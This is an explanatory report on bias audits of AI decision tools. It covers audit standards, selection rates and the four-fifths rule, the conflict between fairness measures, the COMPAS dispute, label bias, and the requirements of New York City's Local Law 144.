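# Bias Audits of AI Systems: Adequate Evidence and Assessment Criteria

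## What a bias audit is

A bias audit is an independent, documented examination that uses stated criteria to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats groups of people differently. Most audited systems help someone make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, lend to or accept as a tenant. Hiring tools supply most of the published examples because New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring and promotion tools since 2023.

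Lawmakers began asking for bias audits before anyone had agreed on what a software audit involves. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that most proposed rules leave auditors to work out their own procedures, and where legislators do give details, these mostly concern the auditor's independence. Researchers also use the word "audit" loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) found in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that people now apply it to almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

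### Two origins of the word

The looseness is partly historical. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic organisations worked with researchers to measure racial discrimination. They had no civil rights statutes to enforce, so they used the results to persuade. By the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development was sponsoring large field tests in which Black and white testers went looking for a home and researchers recorded how sellers and landlords treated them. Social scientists call these tests audit studies. Vecchione and colleagues describe how researchers later replaced the human testers with matched letters and résumés, which cost less and give more control. Both forms depend on deception, because the landlord or employer must not know that anyone is testing them.

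In a financial audit, by contrast, a company opens its books to an outside auditor, who gives an opinion on whether the accounts are reliable so that investors, lenders and regulators can act on them. Lam and colleagues model their proposal for AI audits on this practice. Bias audits take their subject from the field tests and, at least in New York, much of their form from accounting. The two traditions differ on whether the organisation being examined should know about the audit and cooperate, and this disagreement has carried over to AI.

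### The elements of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a general standard on auditing, ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*. It defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. This wording appears in both the 2018 edition and the final draft of the 2026 edition, which replaced the 2018 edition in May. The standard is written for audits of management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, objectives and processes, but ISO allows other uses if the auditors give special thought to the competence they need. A bias auditor can therefore use the definition to structure an audit but needs another source for the measures of bias.

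An invented case shows what each element contributes. A supermarket chain uses a résumé screener to fill store-manager jobs. The screener scores every résumé out of 100, and the chain interviews everyone who scores 60 or more. In one year, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women get interviews.

*Systematic* means that the auditor follows a plan that somebody else could follow too. ISO wants auditors working separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. If an engineer without a plan feeds a dozen résumés into the screener, sees nothing odd and stops, nobody else can repeat the test.

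ISO asks auditors to be independent of the activity under audit "wherever practicable" and to avoid conflicts of interest in every case. Under a note to the definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reprints in *Audit*, the people who check a thing must not be responsible for it. If the product manager who chose the cutoff of 60 also audits the screener, that manager decides which months of applications to count and what to do with incomplete ones. Small choices like these can change the result, and they can all push it in the same direction even if the manager is honest.

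Without the documentation, the chain can still announce that its screener passed, but a rejected applicant, a regulator or next year's auditor will not be able to find out which applications the auditor counted. ISO also expects the report to record significant obstacles and any unresolved disagreement between the auditor and the organisation. For example, readers should learn if the vendor withheld the applications from March.

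ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. The vendor's statement that the software never uses gender is not audit evidence until somebody can verify it, and even if true, it would not show how many women were selected for interviews. The log of scores and the list of interviews would show that. Auditors have limited time, so they usually examine a sample, and ISO links the confidence that a conclusion deserves to how the auditor drew the sample. A sample of applications from one city, for example, is weak evidence about a national chain.

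An auditor who has evidence but no criteria can report that 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women got an interview, but can't say whether a gap of ten points is acceptable. The chain will be tempted to decide that after it has seen the number. Lam and colleagues therefore want criteria to be verifiable or observable conditions, clear enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each. "The screener is fair" is too vague to qualify, but "Over all applications received in 2026, women advance at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate" does qualify, whether or not four-fifths is the right threshold.

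The last element is the finding, which states how the evidence compares with the criteria. Without it, readers get only statistics, which they can interpret as they like. Under ISO's definition, an audit determines the *extent* to which the system fulfils the criteria, so a finding can be mixed. The screener might meet its criterion for women and miss it for one ethnic group, while another group has only six applicants, too few for the auditor to judge. Lam and colleagues ask for a firmer outcome, such as pass or fail, because other people have to act on the report. A firm verdict is easier to use, but in this example it would hide how the results differ by group.

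### What counts as bias

In a bias audit, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people. An isolated error, such as software garbling one woman's résumé, does not count. The difference need not be wrongful or intentional.

Statisticians use "bias" differently, to mean the average value of an estimate over many repeated samples minus the true value. A screener that scores every applicant five points too high is statistically biased, but it makes the same error for men and women. Conversely, software that predicts without statistical bias whom the chain's past managers would have picked will reproduce any preference those managers had for men.

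Bias can also mean political slant. Vecchione and colleagues note that some studies called audits measure the balance of political views in the content an algorithm selects. A bias audit does not look for this, because it is a property of the content. Gaps in accuracy are harder to classify. Researchers have shown that some systems make more mistakes about some groups than about others, and Vecchione and colleagues point out that this differs in nature from the discriminatory treatment that field tests were designed to detect. These gaps still fall under the definition, because they can lead to worse treatment. For example, a tool that scores recorded interviews treats a group worse if it misrecognizes that group's speech more often.

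### Other evaluations, and the dispute over outsiders

Several kinds of evaluation resemble a bias audit, and a company may describe any of them as one. A benchmark score measures how a model did on a fixed set of test items. The supermarket chain could use it to compare the underlying model with others, but the benchmark doesn't use the chain's applicants or its cutoff of 60. An auditor might accept a benchmark score as one piece of evidence.

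An impact assessment identifies what could go wrong, for whom and how badly. Its output is open-ended, typically a ranked list of risks, and organisations usually write their own. Lam and colleagues distinguish it from an audit for those reasons. Continuous monitoring has no natural end. The chain's staff watch the interview rates week by week and react when the rates drift, whereas an auditor examines a set period and delivers a conclusion about it.

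The definitions differ on internal review. ISO recognises internal audits, which it also calls first-party audits, as long as the auditors are independent of the activity they examine where practicable. A separate audit department at the chain could qualify. Lam and colleagues class internal audits as self-assessment, along with work by outside contractors who lack robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. The difference hardly matters to a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but it matters a good deal to an applicant who has to take the result on trust. A review by the team that built the screener satisfies neither definition.

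Other writers define auditing much more broadly. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, include risk assessments before release and ongoing monitoring. They also distinguish three kinds of auditor: internal auditors, who come from inside the organisation; external auditors, who are independent but under contract to it; and third-party auditors, who have no such contract and include regulators, journalists and non-profit organisations.

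Whether journalists belong there is disputed. Lam and colleagues argue that they do not. Following earlier work by Raji and colleagues, they hold that scrutiny without adequate access to the system may be useful but is not an audit in the conventional sense. They also argue that the purposes differ, since an outside investigation pressures a company by exposing its faults, while an audit on the financial model assures people who need to rely on the company. They add that journalists themselves tend to speak of "analyses" or "investigations", and that mostly academics cite this work as exemplary auditing. All six authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, a company that performs audits under the New York law, so they have both practical experience and a commercial stake in the answer.

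The case for the wider usage starts from independence. An organisation has the least influence over an investigator it never hired, and Lam and colleagues themselves accept the lack of a contract with the organisation as one way of being independent. The housing tests of the 1970s would have been worthless if the landlords had cooperated. Cen and Alur set the minimum access for an audit at black-box access, meaning that the auditor can submit inputs they choose and observe the outputs without seeing the system's inner workings. Any member of the public has this level of access to a search engine or a chatbot.

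An outsider can send made-up job applications to the supermarket chain, but will see only whether the chain calls back, not the screening software's output. A callback may depend on a recruiter as well as on the software.

Outsiders also have to guess which settings customers use. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition product, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored the 99 per cent confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The testers replied that they had used 80 per cent because it was the default. Vecchione and colleagues, who recount the exchange, favour testing systems under actual rather than ideal conditions of use. An auditor with access to customers' records could have checked which threshold the customers used.

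ISO's definition does not require the company's cooperation, so its elements are a better guide to what counts as an audit than the investigator's profession. A newsroom that sets its criteria beforehand, publishes its method and can obtain the relevant evidence has done an audit. Many investigations will lack adequate evidence because the company holds the records. A hired auditor who accepts whatever spreadsheet the client sends also lacks adequate evidence.

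### Selection rates, impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

Auditors of hiring tools mostly rely on two quantities. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. At the supermarket chain, the men's selection rate is 50/100, or 0.5, and the women's is 40/100, or 0.4. The women's impact ratio is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

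With more than two groups, everything depends on which group comes out highest. In another invented year, the chain's figures by ethnic group look like this:

| Group | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| White | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Hispanic | 100 | 42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Black | 100 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

An auditor who compared Black applicants with white applicants, the largest group, would get a ratio of 0.38/0.45, or about 0.84. Comparing them with the group that has the highest rate gives 0.76. Only the second ratio falls below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

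The line comes from the *four-fifths rule* in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies to employers. According to the text in EEOC (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above that threshold as such evidence. The ratio for the women at the supermarket is exactly four-fifths. If 39 of them had advanced, it would have been 0.78.

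One person can change the result. If 3 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women advance, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would have closed the gap. The guidelines therefore allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may still count when it is both statistically and practically significant, or when the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count when it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or when special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical. The ratio also does not show the absolute size of the gap. If 5 of 100 men and 4 of 100 women advance, the ratio is again 0.8, though the gap is now one person rather than ten.

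Adverse impact is a substantially lower rate of favourable outcomes for one group, regardless of intent. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, as when a recruiter sets a screening tool to deduct points from women.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. It serves the legal theory of disparate impact, which JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces to the 1971 Supreme Court decision *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory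 Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII or, according to the EEOC, how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors could still compute impact ratios, but they would lose the EEOC's authority for the 0.8 threshold.

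## Measures of bias and why they can conflict

An auditor can compute a selection rate knowing only each applicant's group and whether the applicant got through. Most other measures of bias also need the *outcome*, meaning whether what the system was predicting turned out to be true. For the supermarket chain's screener, the outcome is whether an applicant would make a good store manager, and for a credit score, it is whether the borrower repays. A group's *base rate*, written p, is the share of its members with a positive outcome, such as the share of women applicants who would manage a store well.

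Comparing predictions with outcomes gives four possible results. A true positive (TP) is a suitable applicant who gets an interview, and a false positive (FP) is an unsuitable one who gets an interview. A false negative (FN) is a suitable applicant whom the screener rejects, and a true negative (TN) is an unsuitable one whom it rejects. A positive prediction can be bad for the person it describes. When courts predict reoffending, for example, a positive prediction means high risk and can keep a defendant in jail.

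### The main measures

| Measure | What must be the same in every group | The complaint when it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | One group gets less of the benefit |
| Equal false positive rates | FPR = FP / (FP + TN) | Among people with a negative outcome, one group gets more positive predictions |
| Equal false negative rates | FNR = FN / (FN + TP) | Among people with a positive outcome, the system misses more of one group |
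| Equal predictive value | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) | A positive prediction is weaker evidence for one group |
| Calibration | P(positive outcome, given score s), for every s | The same score means different things |
| Conditional selection rates | P(selected, given qualifications x), for every x | Equally qualified people have different chances |

The impact ratio is based on the standard of equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this standard well suited to employment and admissions, where an institution may want, or be legally required, to select people from each group in equal proportion, but hard to justify for predicting crime. It is also practical for hiring, because employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who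 work for the AI auditing company Eticas.ai, point out in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that an impact ratio doesn't need this information. The main objection to the standard is that, as Hedden (2021) notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, a system that predicted everyone perfectly would still select two groups at different rates if their base rates differed.

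People who defend equal error rates hold that two applicants who would perform equally well should have the same chance of an interview. Computer scientists use the term *equalized odds* when groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. How much each error matters depends on what the prediction leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a risk score with more false positives among Black inmates. This seems unfair to them if a high score leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. In hiring, the false negative is the error that hurts applicants, so an auditor might give that rate the most weight. Auditors also need to check which denominator a source uses for each rate. The same encyclopedia entry defines the false positive rate as the share of positive predictions that are wrong, which is one minus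 the positive predictive value.

Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, matters most to people who act on the prediction. If 80 per cent of the men the screener recommends are suitable but only 60 per cent of the women are, a recruiter will learn to trust its recommendations of women less. Calibration applies the same requirement at every score instead of at a single cutoff. Some writers also require the score to equal the probability, so that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 have a positive outcome. Hedden defends this strict version as the only statistical measure that fairness might require. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If most of the men above the cutoff score near 0.9 and most of the women near 0.65, a larger share of the men the chain interviews will be suitable, even though each score means the same for both groups.

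Conditional measures compare similar people, for example men and women who both have five years of experience in retail, but choosing which qualifications to hold fixed is difficult. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on designing experiments with fairness in mind, shows that holding another variable fixed lets through whatever group disparity that variable carries. For example, if earlier employers rarely promoted women and an auditor compares only applicants who have already run a store, the women who were held back drop out of the comparison and the gap may vanish from the report. Some philosophers even doubt that anyone can separate qualifications from group membership. In an example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hiring algorithm favours mathematics graduates. People steer men towards mathematics and women away from it, so the degree is arguably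 part of what being a man or a woman involves.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed why an auditor usually cannot avoid choosing among the measures by requiring all of them at once. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p.

- The group has pN suitable people. The screener misses a share FNR of them, so TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
- By definition PPV = TP / (TP + FP). Rearranging gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
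- The other (1 − p)N people are unsuitable, so FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).

Putting the first two lines into the third gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p/(1 − p) on the right-hand side can differ between them, so any difference in base rates produces a difference in false positive rates. For a tool that finds at least some suitable people, the only exception is a PPV of 1, which means there are no false positives and makes the right-hand side zero for both groups.

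Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply to the chain, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the screener has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and interviewed (TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Suitable and turned away (FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable and interviewed (FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable and turned away (TN) | 400 | 760 |
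| Predictive value | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |

The screener passes on predictive value and false negatives. It fails on false positives, because an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. It also fails badly on selection rates, where the impact ratio is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4.

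The chain can close any one of these gaps, but doing so opens another. If it interviewed more unsuitable people from group B until the false positive rates matched at 0.20, it would interview 160 unsuitable applicants alongside the 160 suitable ones, and the group's predictive value would fall to 0.5. It could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05 and hold predictive value at 0.8, but it would then interview only 100 suitable people from that group and turn away the other 400. If it interviewed 500 people from each group to equalise selection rates, at least 300 of those from group B would be unsuitable, because the group has only 200 suitable applicants.

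*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. It considers three conditions: the score is strictly calibrated in each group, people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people with a negative outcome also have the same average score in both groups. No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

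For each group, let p be the base rate, x the average score of people with a positive outcome, and y the average score of people with a negative one. Strict calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). The argument applies however the scores are produced, including by a panel of human recruiters.

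### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict concerns COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, reported for the news organisation ProPublica that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters used a public records request to get two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated medium and high scores alike as a prediction that the person would reoffend. For the defendants with two full years of records, the results were:

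| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe used the same data to reject the conclusion of racial bias and proposed predictive parity as the measure instead. By that measure, a higher score was about equally reliable for both groups and, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Flores and colleagues added that the scores were calibrated.

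Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as high risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that when only the top category was counted, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times that for white defendants. The same reply wrongly inferred from another statistic, the likelihood ratio, that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. Its own table shows that 59 per cent of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of the Black defendants.

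None of this changed the main figures, which both sides could have accepted. An auditor using a New York-style impact ratio would have reached a third result. If a low score is the favourable outcome, ProPublica's counts give selection rates of 41 per cent for Black defendants and 65 per cent for white defendants, a ratio of 0.63.

Chouldechova's identity shows that some gap in error rates was unavoidable because base rates differed and predictive values were close, but it does not justify a gap of that size. With the predictive value held at the white defendants' level, lowering the Black defendants' false positive rate to match would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova found, however, that letting the predictive values differ even slightly allowed a wide range of other combinations of error rates. One way to reach them is to set a different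 cutoff for each race, which raises its own fairness problem.

Differences in criminal record did not account for the whole gap either. Chouldechova calculated that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high-risk score. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, their odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### The argument that no audit can certify a system as unbiased

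Some writers draw a sweeping conclusion from results like these. Hedden quotes one of them, Johnson: "There is no such thing as an unbiased program." If that is right, an auditor who certifies a system as unbiased is always wrong. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system is unbiased only if it satisfies every measure that captures a real form of unfairness between groups.
2. Equal error rates capture one real form, and calibration or equal predictive value captures another.
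3. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no system can satisfy both.
4. In practice, base rates usually differ and predictions are imperfect.
5. So almost every system in use is biased, and an auditor who certifies one as unbiased certifies something false.

The mathematical step is sound, but its scope is narrower than people sometimes suppose. Reich and Vijaykumar, discussed in Elzayn and Goldin's *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), showed that a calibrated score can be used to make yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates, because calibration then applies to the score and equal error rates apply to the decision. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal predictive value can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, since base rates are then no longer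 fixed. This may help someone designing a rule, but an auditor examines a past period, in which behaviour and base rates are already fixed.

The claim that both families of measures capture real unfairness is easier to dispute. In Hedden's counterexample, each person has a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 3/10 in room A and 4/10 in room B, the false negative rates are 1/10 and 4/10, and the predictive values are 3/4 and 3/5. These differences arise because room B has more coins that are hard to predict, and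 nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. Of the eleven measures Hedden examines, only strict calibration holds in this example. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one group of researchers accepts that the measures are not necessary for fairness in every system. They argue, however, that Hedden's example, which groups people by room rather than race, does not carry over to most automated decisions, where some of the measures might still be necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen questions calibration as well, arguing in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring people do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias. Hedden's example does seem to defeat the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.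 But it stipulates that the coin labels are free of bias, and an auditor of a real screener can't assume the same about the contents of a résumé, so unequal error rates remain a reason to investigate, as Hedden allows.

The requirement to satisfy *every* measure also makes bias all or nothing, and Elzayn and Goldin think this is a mistake. They study scores that are calibrated over the whole population, though perhaps not within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that a weighted sum of the calibration gap and the gaps in average scores equals a fixed total, which they call the unfairness budget:

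**budget = mean squared error × (group A's share of people with a positive outcome − its share of people with a negative outcome)**

In the worked example, group A supplies 500 of the 700 suitable applicants and 500 of the 1,300 unsuitable ones, so the bracket is 0.71 − 0.38, or about 0.33. Halving the score's squared error would halve the budget. In the experiments, many standard methods for making a model fairer mostly swapped one kind of gap for another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. The gaps in the sum can be positive or negative, so two gaps can cancel in the total even though both still affect people.

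Small gaps may be tolerable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that nearly satisfied the conflicting measures. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come *arbitrarily* close to meeting all three of their conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, which does not rule out meeting them within moderate tolerances. How close a model can come depends on the case. In the worked example, interviewing more unsuitable people from group B until the false positive rates were within five percentage points of each other would lower that group's predictive value from 0.80 to 0.57.

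Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, generalize the argument so that it holds even when base rates are equal. They prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, a system can pass any finite checklist of measures and still fail some further one. But the theorem guarantees only that some unequal comparison exists, and that comparison may not matter morally, such as one based on how far men and women live from the store. Few people would expect an audit to prove equality in every respect.

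The argument is therefore a valid objection to a certificate that only calls a system "unbiased", but not to a specific finding such as "false negative rates for men and women differed by less than three points in 2026", which can be true whatever the other measures show.

### Choosing a measure for the decision

One response to the impossibility results is to choose the measures that matter for the decision, since no audit needs all of them. An auditor can ask what the decision is for, who suffers from each kind of error, and which inequality would be hardest to defend. If a recruiter reads the screener's scores, calibration matters because the recruiter relies on what the scores mean. If the screener rejects people automatically, a false negative is the error that most harms a suitable applicant. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) develops this approach into a framework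 in which the user first states how a decision benefits or harms the people it concerns, then builds a group measure to fit. The common measures are special cases of this framework, which makes the moral assumptions behind each one easier to see.

People can reasonably disagree about which fairness measure to use. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants focused on fair outcomes and matched measures to personal characteristics, producing 128 pairings. They could pick from eight measures or define their own. They chose measures of both individual and group fairness, and used different measures for different characteristics. Some wanted to control disparities across everyone, and rejected measures that covered only qualified or only unqualified people.

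*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists conflicting considerations, including the interests of those affected, people's own sense of fairness and the law. Researchers have published decision diagrams to guide the choice of measure, but these mostly show how complicated it is. Even the choice between a difference and a ratio matters, because the same gap in selection rates, for example, can look small by one and large by the other.

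The law does not settle which measure of bias to use. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) examine 15 US civil enforcement actions and describe a large gap between academic fairness measures and what investigators need. They also think machine learning researchers rely too heavily on the four-fifths rule.

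This freedom is one more reason to fix the criteria beforehand. Otherwise, a company that wanted to pass in the worked example could pick predictive value or false negatives and report equal treatment. The auditor should also publish the four counts for each group, where available, so that readers can calculate other measures.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Error rates, predictive value and calibration all assume that the recorded outcome is correct. In the COMPAS data, that outcome was a new arrest, although the courts care about new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some people with no new arrest had probably reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, every measure based on arrests is off by an unknown amount. This problem affects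 both sides of the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, since they relied on the same records.

In hiring, a version of this problem is known as *label bias*. Employers often use managers' ratings as the outcome that software learns to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes employers who rate a woman as unreliable and a man as reliable, although both miss work equally often. An auditor who checks the software against the same ratings it learned from will find it accurate, even if it repeats the employers' bias.

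The worked example shows how large the error can be. Suppose group B really has 300 suitable applicants, but managers would have rated 100 of them as unsuitable. If these 100 are spread evenly among the 800 people recorded as unsuitable, the screener interviews 5 of them and turns away 95. The audit still reports that the screener misses 40 of 200 suitable people, or 20 per cent, when it actually misses 135 of 300, or 45 per cent.

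Experiments suggest that label bias is a serious problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports tests in which some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels in the training data were changed to negative. In every dataset tested, models trained on the altered data found fewer of that group's deserving members, and the effect was considerably stronger than that of having too few examples from the group. Deleting the group label does not reliably solve the problem. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a model is more likely to inherit biased judgements when its representation of an application implicitly encodes group membership, as the text of a résumé often does.

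An auditor can sometimes find a better outcome measure, such as a store's sales instead of a manager's opinion of the person running it, although sales also depend on which store that person was assigned. Alternatively, the auditor can return to selection rates, which don't require outcome data and so aren't affected by bias in it.

### Whether the tool measures anything relevant

Selection rates have the opposite weakness, because a useless tool can pass. If the supermarket chain replaced its screener with a lottery, men and women would get interviews at about the same rate and the impact ratio would be close to 1, but the chain would learn nothing about who could run a store. Smola and Smola make the same point formally, noting that giving everyone the same score produces equal selection rates but carries no information. When base rates are equal, such a score can meet all three of Kleinberg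 and colleagues' conditions.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino warn that equal impact ratios do not show that a hiring tool assesses qualifications accurately. An auditor needs separate evidence of this accuracy, or *validity*, such as a comparison of scores with later job performance. Validity matters legally because an employer may have to defend a tool as job-related. It also matters to applicants, because someone rejected over a meaningless score has a legitimate complaint even if the tool rejects every group equally often. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Creel and Hellman think that arbitrary rejection by a single firm may not be a moral wrong, but becomes a concern when many firms use the same tool and the same person is rejected everywhere.

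A valid test can also produce unequal results. A test of lifting strength for warehouse work may predict performance well and still select far fewer women than men. COMPAS raised questions about both validity and equality, though the public argument was mostly about equality. ProPublica found that when one defendant reoffended and another did not, COMPAS gave the reoffender the higher risk score about 64 per cent of the time. Northpointe's own study put the figure at 68 per cent, just short of the 70 per cent that the company described as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy.

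## Turning a rule into criteria that an auditor can check

A measure of bias needs more detail before it can serve as an audit criterion. "Equal selection rates" does not specify which applicants to count, over what period, or how close to equal is close enough. Accountants face the same problem when they audit something other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions. Under ISAE 3000, their international standard for that work, criteria should have the five qualities below, which are applied here to the supermarket chain's résumé screener.

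| Quality | What it asks of criteria | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | They help readers make their decisions | "The training data contain as many men as women." The chain could meet this and still interview far fewer women. |
| Completeness | They omit nothing that could change those decisions | "The ratios for women and for Black applicants are both at least 0.8." Black women could still do much worse than everyone else. |
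| Reliability | Different auditors would apply them consistently | "There are no significant disparities." One auditor runs a statistical test, and another judges by eye. |
| Neutrality | They do not favour a particular result | "The impact ratio is at least 0.8 at a cutoff of 55." The vendor picked 55 because the ratio is lower at the real cutoff of 60. |
| Understandability | Readers can tell what they mean | "Divergence between group score distributions is below 0.05 nats." Few applicants could tell whether that is good. |

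Improving a criterion in one respect can make it worse in another. Anyone with the chain's records can check whether women advance at a rate at least four-fifths of the men's, but this doesn't show whether the scores predict good management. A criterion such as "the screener treats applicants fairly in all respects" is complete, but each auditor would apply it differently. Lam and colleagues think lawmakers face the same choice, because very specific rules turn the audit into a checklist and very broad ones are too easy to pass.

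### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. It defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes testing for disparate impact by race, ethnicity and sex. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

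The council left the calculations to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), whose *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets them out and narrows the range of tools covered. The law covers tools that produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The rule limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If the supermarket chain gave equal weight to the screener's score and a manager's reading of the résumé, it would not need an audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, explains that the chain also would not need one for software that searches old résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied for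 a specific job.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For a tool that scores them, the rule instead uses a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Auditors don't have to choose a cutoff, which helps reliability, but the result can be irrelevant to the actual decision. Suppose the screener scores 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the chain then interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, women get interviews at one-third of the men's rate.

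The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculations for each type. The summary must also include the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

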